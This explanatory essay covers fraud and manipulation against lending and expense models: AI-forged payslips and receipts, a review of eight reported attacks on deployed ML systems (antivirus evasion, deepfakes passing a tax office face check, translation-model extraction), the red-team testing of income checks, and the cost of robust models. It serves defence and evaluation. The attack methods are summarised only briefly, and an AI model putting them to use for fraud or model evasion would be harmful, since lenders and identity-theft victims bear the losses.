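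To detect displacement, an operator has to measure the features it doesn't guard as well as those it does. Suppose audits of 1,000 applications found 60 false incomes and 30 false asset figures before a lender began checking incomes, and 10 false incomes and 65 false asset figures afterwards. The check reduced false incomes by 50, but the total number of false figures fell by only 15.

### When forgery gets cheaper

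A limit that held last year may not hold now. In Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026), a computing professional explains that asking for a payslip used to deter many people because a convincing forgery took specialist software or design skills. AI tools have removed that obstacle. The clearest evidence is the rise in AI-made receipts, which accounted for none of the fraudulent documents that AppZen flagged in March 2025 and, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (2025), about 14% that September. PYMNTS puts the share at 70.8% by mid-May 2026.

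These figures show how people forge receipts but don't measure how many they forge. AI's share of the fakes would rise even if AI fakes replaced older ones made from templates, or if the software got better at recognising AI. AppZen's co-founder says fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts. That can be consistent with Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026), in which 34% of the American and British professionals surveyed admitted to making a fake receipt with AI. If each of them did it once and everyone submitted 100 receipts, only 0.34% of receipts would be fake. Some of the fakes may also replace genuine receipts that people had lost. Both companies sell expense software.

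The evidence on payslips is weaker. In the survey behind the Information Age headline, 18% of 1,018 Australian borrowers said they had used AI to create or alter a document for a home loan application, and 6% had used it for payslips or other proof of income. The survey didn't separate false documents from truthful ones, so it can't support the word "fake" in the headline. The press also reported that AI-generated documents had helped people obtain the suspect Commonwealth Bank loans, but according to Information Age, neither the bank nor the authorities had disclosed how anyone used AI.

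Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools to forge ID* describes an Indian police case in which two men allegedly altered other people's identity documents and took out more than 70 loans from online lenders that required no physical verification. One case can show that the method is possible, but not that it is common.

Cheaper forgery changes what a document proves. Let $q$ be the share of applicants whose stated income is false, and $\varphi$ the share of those applicants who can produce a convincing payslip. If every honest applicant has a payslip, the chance that an income is false despite a convincing payslip is

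$$\frac{q\varphi}{q\varphi+1-q}.$$

Suppose one applicant in ten states a false income. If 5% of those applicants can forge a payslip, about one convincing payslip in 180 is false. If 90% can, one in 11 is false. If all of them can, one in ten is false, the same as the share of false incomes among all applicants, so the lender learns nothing from the payslip. More applicants may also state false incomes as forgery becomes easier.

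Asking for more documents used to make lying harder. If 5% of liars could forge each of three documents, and the three skills were independent, only one liar in 8,000 could forge all three. The extra documents no longer help if one program can produce a whole matching set. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can create a long paper trail for a non-existent vendor.

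Deterrence also weakens if AI makes faking cheaper. In the earlier example, faking her income would have cost the applicant 0.3, and a 15% chance of detection was enough to keep her honest. If AI cuts that cost to 0.05, her gaming rent rises from 0.3 to 0.55, and the lender needs a 27.5% chance of detection to deter her. Fakes also become harder to detect by inspection. Experian's fraud chief calls AI-made documents "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*), although his company has a commercial interest in the problem.

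A forged payslip doesn't change the employer's records. Martin (2026) reports in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* that two Australian broker groups advise verifying at the source. A finance professor interviewed by Information Age worries that giving lenders tax records would expose sensitive data to theft and to uses such as marketing. She suggests that the tax office confirm only whether a declared income roughly matches its records. That would protect privacy, but it would still let through exaggerations small enough to count as a rough match.

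### Eight attacks said to be real

Raff and colleagues (preprint 2023, published 2025) reviewed how often attackers have really used machine learning to defeat deployed models. They started from a public list of case studies kept by the research organisation MITRE, then dropped cases with no other detailed account and those that relied only on human effort, such as the Tay chatbot case. They also added well-known papers that describe their attacks as practical or real-world, for a total of eight cases.

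The review gives six reasons for discounting an attack: the attacker had an easier alternative; a real attacker wouldn't achieve their goal; methods outside machine learning could largely prevent it; it happened only on curated academic data; academics carried it out under realistic conditions but without malice; or someone reported the weakness to the victim, who dealt with it.

| Case | Why the review discounts it | Remedy it suggests |
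|---|---|---|
| Text copied from an antivirus product's safe list makes malware look harmless | Reported to the company, which responded | A robust model, one of the few workable options |
| A badly configured server exposes a face recognition service's code and training data | Reported to the company, which responded | A robust model as a second defence; originals kept offline; match-or-no-match answers |
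| A copy of a spam filter helps messages get past the original | Reported; the product's other defences still worked | None needed |
| Deepfakes pass a Chinese tax office's face check | Ordinary security could have largely prevented it | Registration in person and a signing key |
| Queries reproduce a translation model | Academic test of one language pair; copying them all is hardly easier than building a new system | None needed |
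| A printed patch on a hat defeats face recognition | Academic test; the patch attracts attention | Crop out the patch or vary the threshold |
| A sound played during speech fools a voice check | Academic test; seems to need a known room | Accept only registered devices |
| Bing allegedly copies Google's search results | None of the six reasons | None needed; little effect on Google's dominance |

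In both cases that call for a robust model, attackers could study the system from the inside, because anyone could buy the antivirus product and take it apart, and the leak exposed the face recognition service's code. Elsewhere, the review treats attacks with full knowledge of the model as impractical against the average company.

It also relies on secrecy when it cites the success rates mentioned earlier (at most 33% with imperfect knowledge, 100% with full knowledge), which come from a 2021 paper that Raff co-wrote. Secrecy is a limit that somebody has to enforce. If a model has a one-in-five chance of leaking, an attack that works 33% of the time without the leak and always with it has an expected success rate of about 46%.

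### Do few known attacks mean few attacks?

Such a review can include an attack only if someone notices it and publishes the details. If victims notice 10% of attacks and details of 5% of those become public, 1,600 attacks would produce eight cases. A bad loan based on a false income looks much like any other bad loan. Commonwealth Bank first learned of its suspected fraud from two whistleblowers, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA self-reports to police over AI $1bn loan fraud* (2026), and the Indian case surfaced when a man found unfamiliar loans damaging his credit score.

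Some of the six reasons are also weak evidence of how likely an attack is. Other people might use the same method even if the researcher who used it acted without malice or warned the company. The review excluded purely human efforts, so it can't show how often people deceive prediction systems by ordinary lying.

The random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend are better evidence because they set a probable upper limit on the attack rate. If a thorough audit of $n$ randomly chosen predictions finds no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 predictions. If the auditors recognise only half of all attacks, the limit doubles to 2%.

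Part of the review is out of date because AI has become more capable. The published version discusses the same eight cases as the preprint, none more recent than 2021. Much of its reassurance comes from the effort and expertise that attacks require, and they now require less of both. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026) describes machine-generated applicants made to look perfect to automated credit models. Lenders and expense departments, at least, can no longer safely assume that attacks are rare.

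The review's advice on remedies has held up better. Most recent forgeries target document checks, and a model that withstands small perturbations would still accept a plausible false salary. Confirming the salary with the employer would catch it. The Chinese tax office's losses to deepfakes were an early example of this problem. Raff and colleagues also listed banks among the institutions at special risk, and expected the balance between risk and cost to change over time.

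### Testing a limit

The most direct way to test the check is to attack it. With the lender's written permission, testers use the tools that a fraudster would have, including current AI tools, to try to get false payslips through the real process. They should try every channel and exploit every exception, such as the one made when an employer doesn't answer. Some testers should be told only to get approval for a loan that the lender ought to refuse, because they may find a simpler attack that the lender hadn't considered.

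The lender should judge the limit by its weakest channel. Suppose testers make 50 attempts through each of four channels and succeed once at branches, twice on the website, never by telephone and 20 times through brokers. The average success rate is 11.5%, but an attacker who knows that brokers are the weakest channel will use one and succeed 40% of the time. The telephone result shows only that the true success rate for that channel is probably below 6%.

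Testers can miss methods that fraudsters have found, so the lender should also compare a random sample of accepted applications with source records, as in the audits described earlier. This comparison should not rely on the check under test. A single false income in the sample disproves the claim that false incomes cannot pass. A match does not prove that an income is true, since the employer may have colluded with the applicant.

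Comparing applications can expose some of that collusion. *Mortgage fraud*, guidance from the law firm MinterEllison, recommends checking documents against other applications as well as trusted data. An invented employer may look ordinary in one application but suspicious when it appears in forty. AUSTRAC found the same warning signs across banks that together cover most of Australia's mortgage market, and its chief executive said individual institutions could not fix the weaknesses alone.

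How often to repeat these tests depends on what the limit relies on. A company that tested its receipt checks in March 2025 and waited a year to retest would have missed the months in which AI-made receipts rose from none of AppZen's flagged fakes to 14% and then higher. Checks that depend on forgery being difficult need testing every few months, and again whenever a much better image generator appears. A lender that checks directly against payroll records can wait longer between tests, unless it changes its software or suppliers.

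The evaluator should record when each limit last passed a test and when that result expires. Once the result expires, the limit is an assumption again, and the evaluator should recalculate the residual loss without it.

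## Deciding whether a system is worth defending

Tests can show that a lender's income check works, but not that it is worth the money. The lender has to decide whether to enforce a particular limit on attackers, whether to replace its model with a robust one, and whether to use the system at all after paying for the defence. The answers can differ, since a check may cost more than the fraud it prevents even though the system is well worth running without it.

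Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can settle whether to enforce a limit and whether to run the system. It is not an established measure of robustness. Let $W(F)$ be the expected value of the system's decisions when attackers can present only the inputs in $F$, and $K(F)$ the cost of enforcing that limit. Tightening the limit from $F$ to $F'$ is worthwhile if

$$W(F')-K(F')>W(F)-K(F).$$

If $W_0$ is the value of the best way of deciding without the system, the system is worth running if

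$$\max_F\,[W(F)-K(F)]>W_0.$$

The earlier lender has 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom would default. Suppose that when everyone tells the truth, its score approves all 700 good applicants and 20 of the bad ones. A good loan earns $1,000, a bad one loses $4,000, and confirming both income and assets at the source costs $50 per applicant.

| Way of deciding | Good loans | Bad loans | Checks or staff | Value |
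|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no checks, nobody lies | 700 | 20 | 0 | $620,000 |
| Score, no checks, every bad risk lies | 700 | 300 | 0 | −$500,000 |
| Score, only income checked, every bad risk lies | 700 | 300 | $25,000 | −$525,000 |
| Score, both figures checked | 700 | 20 | $50,000 | $570,000 |
| Score that ignores income and assets | 550 | 60 | 0 | $310,000 |
| Loan officers instead of the score | 600 | 50 | $150,000 | $250,000 |

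With both figures checked, the score beats the loan officers by $320,000. The lender can conclude this without knowing how many applicants would lie, because the $570,000 already allows for the worst they can do under the checks.

The lender does need to know how many people would lie before it pays for the checks. Its worst case is $1,070,000 better with the checks than without them, but it would save that much only if all 280 of the remaining bad risks would otherwise lie. If $k$ of them would, the unchecked score is worth $620,000 − $4,000$k$, so the checks pay for themselves if at least 13 would lie. If fewer would, the lender should run the score unchecked. If the lender could not check, the score would still do better with the two figures than without them as long as no more than 77 people lied.

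The comparison is fair only if the alternative faces the same attackers. An applicant who forges a payslip to get a better score can also show it to a loan officer, and the lender could confirm incomes for its loan officers too. The cost of checking should include the profit lost from honest customers. If 30 good applicants could not document their income, the lender would lose another $30,000 in profit and would need to stop 20 liars to break even.

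### How much accuracy a robust model can give up

A robust model makes fewer mistakes on attacked inputs but usually makes more on ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the attack rate. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. The expected cost per prediction is then

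$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p$$

for the ordinary model and

$$(1-A+z)\,\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big]$$

for the robust one. Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model still breaks even:

$$z^*=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z^*=pA$, the accuracy times the attack rate. For a model that is 95% accurate, the robust version can lose the following percentage points of accuracy.

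| Cost of a successful attack | 1% of predictions attacked | 0.1% of predictions attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Ten times an ordinary error | 8.7 | 0.94 |

At a 1% attack rate and equal costs, the robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate, an example Raff and colleagues give. Their general equation has a misprint, a missing $z$, in both the published version and the 2023 preprint. As printed, it implies that the models break even at equal costs only if $pA=1$. Their equal-cost result and the 94.05% figure are correct.

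The formula does not support their conclusion that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the standard model is least accurate. $pA$ rises with accuracy, so a less accurate model can give up less. At a 1% attack rate, a model that is 60% accurate can give up only 0.6 points. A robust version of a poor model would get many of the attacked cases wrong anyway.

Both assumptions about how often attacks succeed favour the robust model. If attacks instead make the ordinary model err half the time and the robust one 20% of the time, all errors cost the same, and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model can give up only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, not 0.95. A model that fails the original test is therefore not worth adopting if the estimates of cost and attack rate are right, but a model that passes may not be worth adopting either.

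### Checking first

Verification lowers the attack rate, which makes a robust model less valuable. Suppose that a lender decides 100,000 applications, that all errors cost the same, and that the robust model gives up half a point of accuracy. Suppose also that people deterred by verification apply honestly instead. The expected numbers of errors are as follows.

| Model | 1% attacked | 0.1% attacked, after verification |
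|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 95% accurate | 5,950 | 5,095 |
| Robust, 94.5% accurate | 5,500 | 5,500 |

Without verification, replacing the ordinary model with the robust one prevents 450 errors. Verification alone prevents 855, and switching to the robust model after that would cause 405 more errors. If an error costs $100, verification is worth up to 85.5 cents per application to a lender with the ordinary model, and nothing to a lender that already has the robust one. A lender that evaluated each defence separately might buy both and make more errors than with verification alone.

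If attacks cost ten times as much as ordinary errors, the robust model is still worth having after verification, because it gives up 0.5 points and could give up as many as 0.94 before it stopped being worthwhile. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court may make them, but a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

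They nevertheless advise most companies against building robust models. That advice depends on their view of how common attacks are and what they cost, because the formula allows a tiny or a large loss of accuracy depending on those two values. For attacks by outsiders with limited knowledge of the model, they put the attack rate at "low" or "medium" and the cost anywhere from low to high. They say these ratings are their own judgement, so a company that loses a lot of money to each fraud should put in its own figures before following the advice.

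An operator can usually measure $A$ and $z$ by testing both models, but it may have little idea of the attack rate. It can turn the formula around to find the rate at which the robust model starts to pay:

$$p^*=\frac{c_n z}{c_n z+c_a(A-z)}.$$

If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, blanking out every feature an attacker can change, as Kireev and colleagues did, would be worthwhile at attack rates above 0.26% for their Twitter accounts, 9.3% for the card payments and 18% for the home loans. If a fraud did ten times as much harm, the threshold for card payments would fall to about 1%. These thresholds are rough, because accuracy on the test data may differ from accuracy on the mix of cases a bank sees.

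### Adding the cost of training

Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a conventional model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Let $D$ be the extra cost of building the robust model and $N$ the number of predictions it makes before the operator has to retrain it. It is worth building if

$$N\,\big[c_a\,p\,A-z\,\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)\big]\ge D.$$

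The bracket is the saving per prediction. When both kinds of error cost the same amount $c$, the condition becomes

$$c\ge\frac{D}{N(pA-z)},$$

provided that $pA$ is greater than $z$. If it isn't, the robust model costs more per prediction than it saves, and no number of predictions can recover the cost of training. The corresponding equation in the published version has a minus sign where the attack cost should be added. The equal-cost result printed below it, $D/(pA-z)$, matches the corrected equation, as long as $D$ means the extra cost per prediction.

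Suppose that an ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and a robust one $100,000, so that $D$ is $99,000. With an accuracy of 95%, an attack rate of 1%, an accuracy loss of half a percentage point and errors that cost $100 each, the robust model saves 45 cents per prediction. It has to make 220,000 predictions to recover $D$, and it has to do so every quarter if the operator retrains quarterly. If verification has already cut the attack rate to 0.1%, the robust model loses 40.5 cents per prediction.

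A defense may add staff costs as well as computing costs. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. A company that has to hire specialists should include their salaries in $D$.

### What audits reveal about the attack rate

Thorough audits of randomly chosen predictions put what Raff and colleagues call a "probabilistic ceiling" on the attack rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random predictions include no attack is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. This is why the earlier rule puts the ceiling at about $3/n$ after $n$ clean audits.

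The break-even attack rate determines how many audits the operator needs. A robust model that lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5% is worth using only if the attack rate exceeds 0.53%, assuming a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. About 570 clean audits, meaning audits that find no attacks, would put the ceiling on the attack rate below that and justify keeping the ordinary model. If an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 0.053% and the operator needs about 5,700 clean audits. At $20 each, these would cost $114,000, more than the robust model in the last example, so it may be cheaper to build the model than to find out whether it is needed.

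If the audits find one attack, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate rises to about $4.7/n$, or 0.83% for 570 audits. That is above the 0.53% threshold, but it doesn't show that the robust model would be worth using, because the observed rate is only 0.18%. The operator has to audit more cases or decide without knowing which model is better.

The ceiling holds only for a random sample. Raff and colleagues also suggest investigating unusual customers, such as someone who seems to live in France but uses a translation service for many language pairs that don't include French. This may catch more attackers per hour of work, but finding none among suspicious customers is weak evidence about the others, and a high rate among them would exaggerate the overall rate. The sample also has to cover the whole period, because audits from the other 51 weeks could all miss a fraud ring that strikes for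 one week a year.

### Measuring manipulation in Kenya

An attack rate does not measure how much worse an operator's decisions will get when people respond to the scoring rule. A field experiment in Kenya measured this directly. Lenders there offer "digital credit", small loans that an app approves partly based on how applicants use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants weekly rewards instead.

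The researchers first estimated what it cost people to change their behaviour. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment, so the researchers could observe their normal habits. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by $d$ units costs $\tfrac12 cd^2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. Someone who earns $\beta$ per unit then does best to change by $d=\beta/c$, so they could estimate $c$ from the average response. Because the payments were random, people's existing habits could not explain the response.

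According to the estimates, paying a typical participant one cent per text sent would lead to about 29 more texts a week. The same payment per call would lead them to make two more calls or receive 0.9 more, depending on which was rewarded. Paying one cent for each additional second in the average length of evening calls would have almost no effect. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

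The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. For the standard kind, they used LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed that behaviour would stay the same. They designed the strategy-robust kind to predict best after people had responded as the cost estimates implied. To predict income, for example, the standard rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the strategy-robust rule subtracted 0.107. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to manipulate, fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

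Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings for being classified as, for example, a high earner. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the rule and a calculator that showed how their behaviour would affect the payment. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical gap between the payment someone received and the payment that matched their true characteristics.

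| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed | Disclosed rule against secret standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% more error |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 9.3% more error |

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the paper, put the 9.3% figure at about 8%. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since the 9.3% has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The standard error for the 23% is 5.9 points. Both figures use the secret standard rule as the baseline. The strategy-robust rule had 11% more error when disclosed than when kept secret.

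Here too, the protected rule was less accurate on behaviour from weeks without incentives. The strategy-robust rule had an error of $3.74, compared with $3.66 for the standard one. Together with the errors under disclosure, these figures imply that the strategy-robust rule has the lower average squared error once roughly 11% of people know the rule and respond as the participants did. The threshold may be lower, since the strategy-robust rule also did slightly better when the researchers kept both rules secret, but that difference could be due to chance.

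The experiment shows which rule to prefer, but not whether either is worth using. In the first week's data, phone use explained only 2.6% of the variation in income. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, that reduces the typical error by about 1.3%, or around 5 cents on an error of $3.55. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error from $3.55 to $3.68. This estimate is too imprecise to rely on, but if it is right, paying everyone the same amount would have been better than using the disclosed rule. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to a small sample of fairly similar people observed for a short time. A lender with better data would lose more from manipulation, so it would have more reason to defend its score.

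Participants broke no rules and actually sent the texts. Inventing a salary could cost much less. The rewards were also close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, so the estimates may not apply to a fraud ring seeking larger sums.

### Estimating manipulation costs more cheaply

Few lenders can run a long experiment on the same people. In the online appendix to the latest version of their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested whether one observation per person would be enough, as when each applicant applies once. They repeatedly drew one incentivised week per participant and estimated the costs from those weeks alone. Averaged over the draws, these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. A lender would have only one such draw, so its estimates would be noisier.

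Asking people is even cheaper. The researchers had 13 experts and 158 online workers predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by these predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the costs estimated from the experiment, but they still helped predict income. With the rule disclosed, the expected error was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey did not improve predictions of intelligence. A survey may be good enough for choosing which features to study in an experiment, but it is a weak basis for a large investment.

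### The most that checking can be worth

Adjusting the score is often cheaper than checking, so a lender should compare checking with the best score it could use without checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a limit on the difference. Let $W^{\text{check}}$ and $W^{\text{none}}$ be the values of the best designs with and without checks, $W^{\text{perfect}}$ the value if everyone got the best feasible outcome, and $W^{\text{drop}}$ the value of the best score that ignores every fakeable feature. Then

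$$0\le W^{\text{check}}-W^{\text{none}}\le W^{\text{perfect}}-W^{\text{drop}}.$$

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the right-hand side the informational value of the fakeable features. The inequality holds because a lender without checks can do at least as well as $W^{\text{drop}}$ by ignoring those features, and no lender with checks can do better than perfect decisions.

For the lender with 1,000 applicants, perfect decisions would be worth $700,000 and the score that ignores income and assets is worth $310,000, so checking can add at most $390,000. The actual gain is smaller, because the lender's score would approve 20 bad loans even if every applicant told the truth. With that score, honest figures add $310,000, or $310 per applicant. If confirming income and assets cost more than that, the lender should ignore them.

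At $50 per applicant, checking income and assets leaves the lender $260,000 better off than ignoring them. A lender that had trusted applicants' figures while every bad risk lied would see its results improve by $1,070,000 after introducing the checks, but it could have gained $810,000 of that at no cost by ignoring income and assets.

Checking can be worth as much as the score would earn without faking, if the score is based only on something applicants can fake. Suppose that 300 applicants are good risks with the top mark on a test, 700 are bad risks with the bottom mark, and anyone can fake the top mark for less than a loan is worth to them. A good loan gains the lender 1 and a bad one loses 1. Without checks, all the bad risks fake the top mark, so the lender does best to refuse everyone and gets 0. Free and perfect checks would raise that to 300. Now suppose that deterring the fakers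 takes a 40% chance of detection, which wrongly flags 4% of honest applicants and costs 0.1 per applicant (40% of the 0.25 that certain detection would cost). The lender then loses 12 good loans and spends 100 on checks, which leaves 188.

The example depends on the test having a top mark. If marks could rise without limit, the lender could set the passing mark so high that only good risks, who start closer to it, would find it worth reaching. Checks would then add little, as they do when the fakeable features carry little information. In the Twitter experiment, blanking out those features lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so even perfect verification of 100,000 accounts would correct only about 200 decisions. If each error costs $10, verification would save about 2 cents per account.

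### Rare disasters

Averages are a poor guide when an attack is very rare and very costly. Suppose one prediction in ten million suffers an attack that costs 100,000 times as much as an ordinary error. The expected cost is the same as if 1% of predictions were attacked and each attack cost as much as an ordinary error, and a robust model could give up about 0.94 points of accuracy. If the attack costs a million times as much as an ordinary error, the model could give up 8.6 points. An operator that has never suffered such an attack can hardly tell which figure is closer to the truth. It would need 30 million audits that found no attack to confirm that the rate was below one in ten million.

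Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report on a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Audits during those months might have found very little. A daily lending cap of $5,000 would have limited that day's loss to the same amount, and the lender wouldn't have needed to estimate the chance of an attack. However, honest borrowers would have had to wait on busy days.

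An operator that compares only expected values may also accept a gamble it could not survive. Suppose that a limit costs a lender $1 million a year and would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the limit looks too expensive. But if the lender has $10 million of capital, going without the limit means about an 18% chance of bankruptcy within 20 years. An operator in this position should first decide how large a loss it could survive and what chance of a larger loss is acceptable, then choose the cheapest defence that meets that standard. If none does, it shouldn't run the system, even if the system looks profitable on average.

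### Costs that fall on other people

The lender's owners may see this differently, because they can lose at most the $10 million, so the disaster costs them an average of $100,000 a year. Depositors, creditors or taxpayers would bear the remaining $40 million. The limit is therefore an even worse investment for the owners, who make the decision, than for everyone combined.

A lender that sells most of its loans, like the bank in the study of "liar's loans", has a similar reason to neglect checks. If the lender in the table bore only 15% of each $4,000 loss, the checks would save it $600 per bad loan. They would pay for themselves only if there were at least 84 liars, instead of 13. With 50 liars, the checks would cost $50,000 and prevent $200,000 of losses, but save the lender only $30,000. If buyers could return every loan that was based on a false income, the lender would bear the whole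 loss again and have reason to check.

Counting the harm to identity theft victims can change the decision about whether to use a robust model. Suppose a fraudulent loan costs the lender no more than an ordinary error, but the total cost is ten times as high when the victim's harm is included. At a 1% attack rate, the most accuracy a robust model can give up is 0.95 percentage points if only the lender's costs count, and 8.7 points if the victim's harm counts too. A model that gives up 3 points therefore fails the first test and passes the second.

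But ordinary errors also harm other people. Giving up 3 points means about 3,000 more wrong decisions among every 100,000 honest applications, and some of those applicants lose a loan they could have repaid. If counting their losses makes an ordinary error ten times as costly too, the ratio between the two costs returns to one and the allowance to 0.95. Leaving out either the victims of fraud or the people wrongly refused would therefore make the model that harms that group more look better than it is. An insurer may also be counting some cases as attacks when doctors are correcting its model's mistakes, as Slee objected.

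The lender should also count applicants' gains and losses when deciding whether to use the score at all. Suppose the score's checks shut out 30 good applicants who cannot document their income, while loan officers working without the score would wrongly refuse 100. A loan is worth $2,000 to each applicant. The lender's advantage from using the score falls from $320,000 to $290,000, but 70 fewer good applicants go without a loan, which is worth $140,000 to them. The total advantage is $430,000, so the case for using the score is stronger than the lender's accounts alone suggest. But the 30 people shut out may mostly be self-employed, and the loan officers might have approved many of them.
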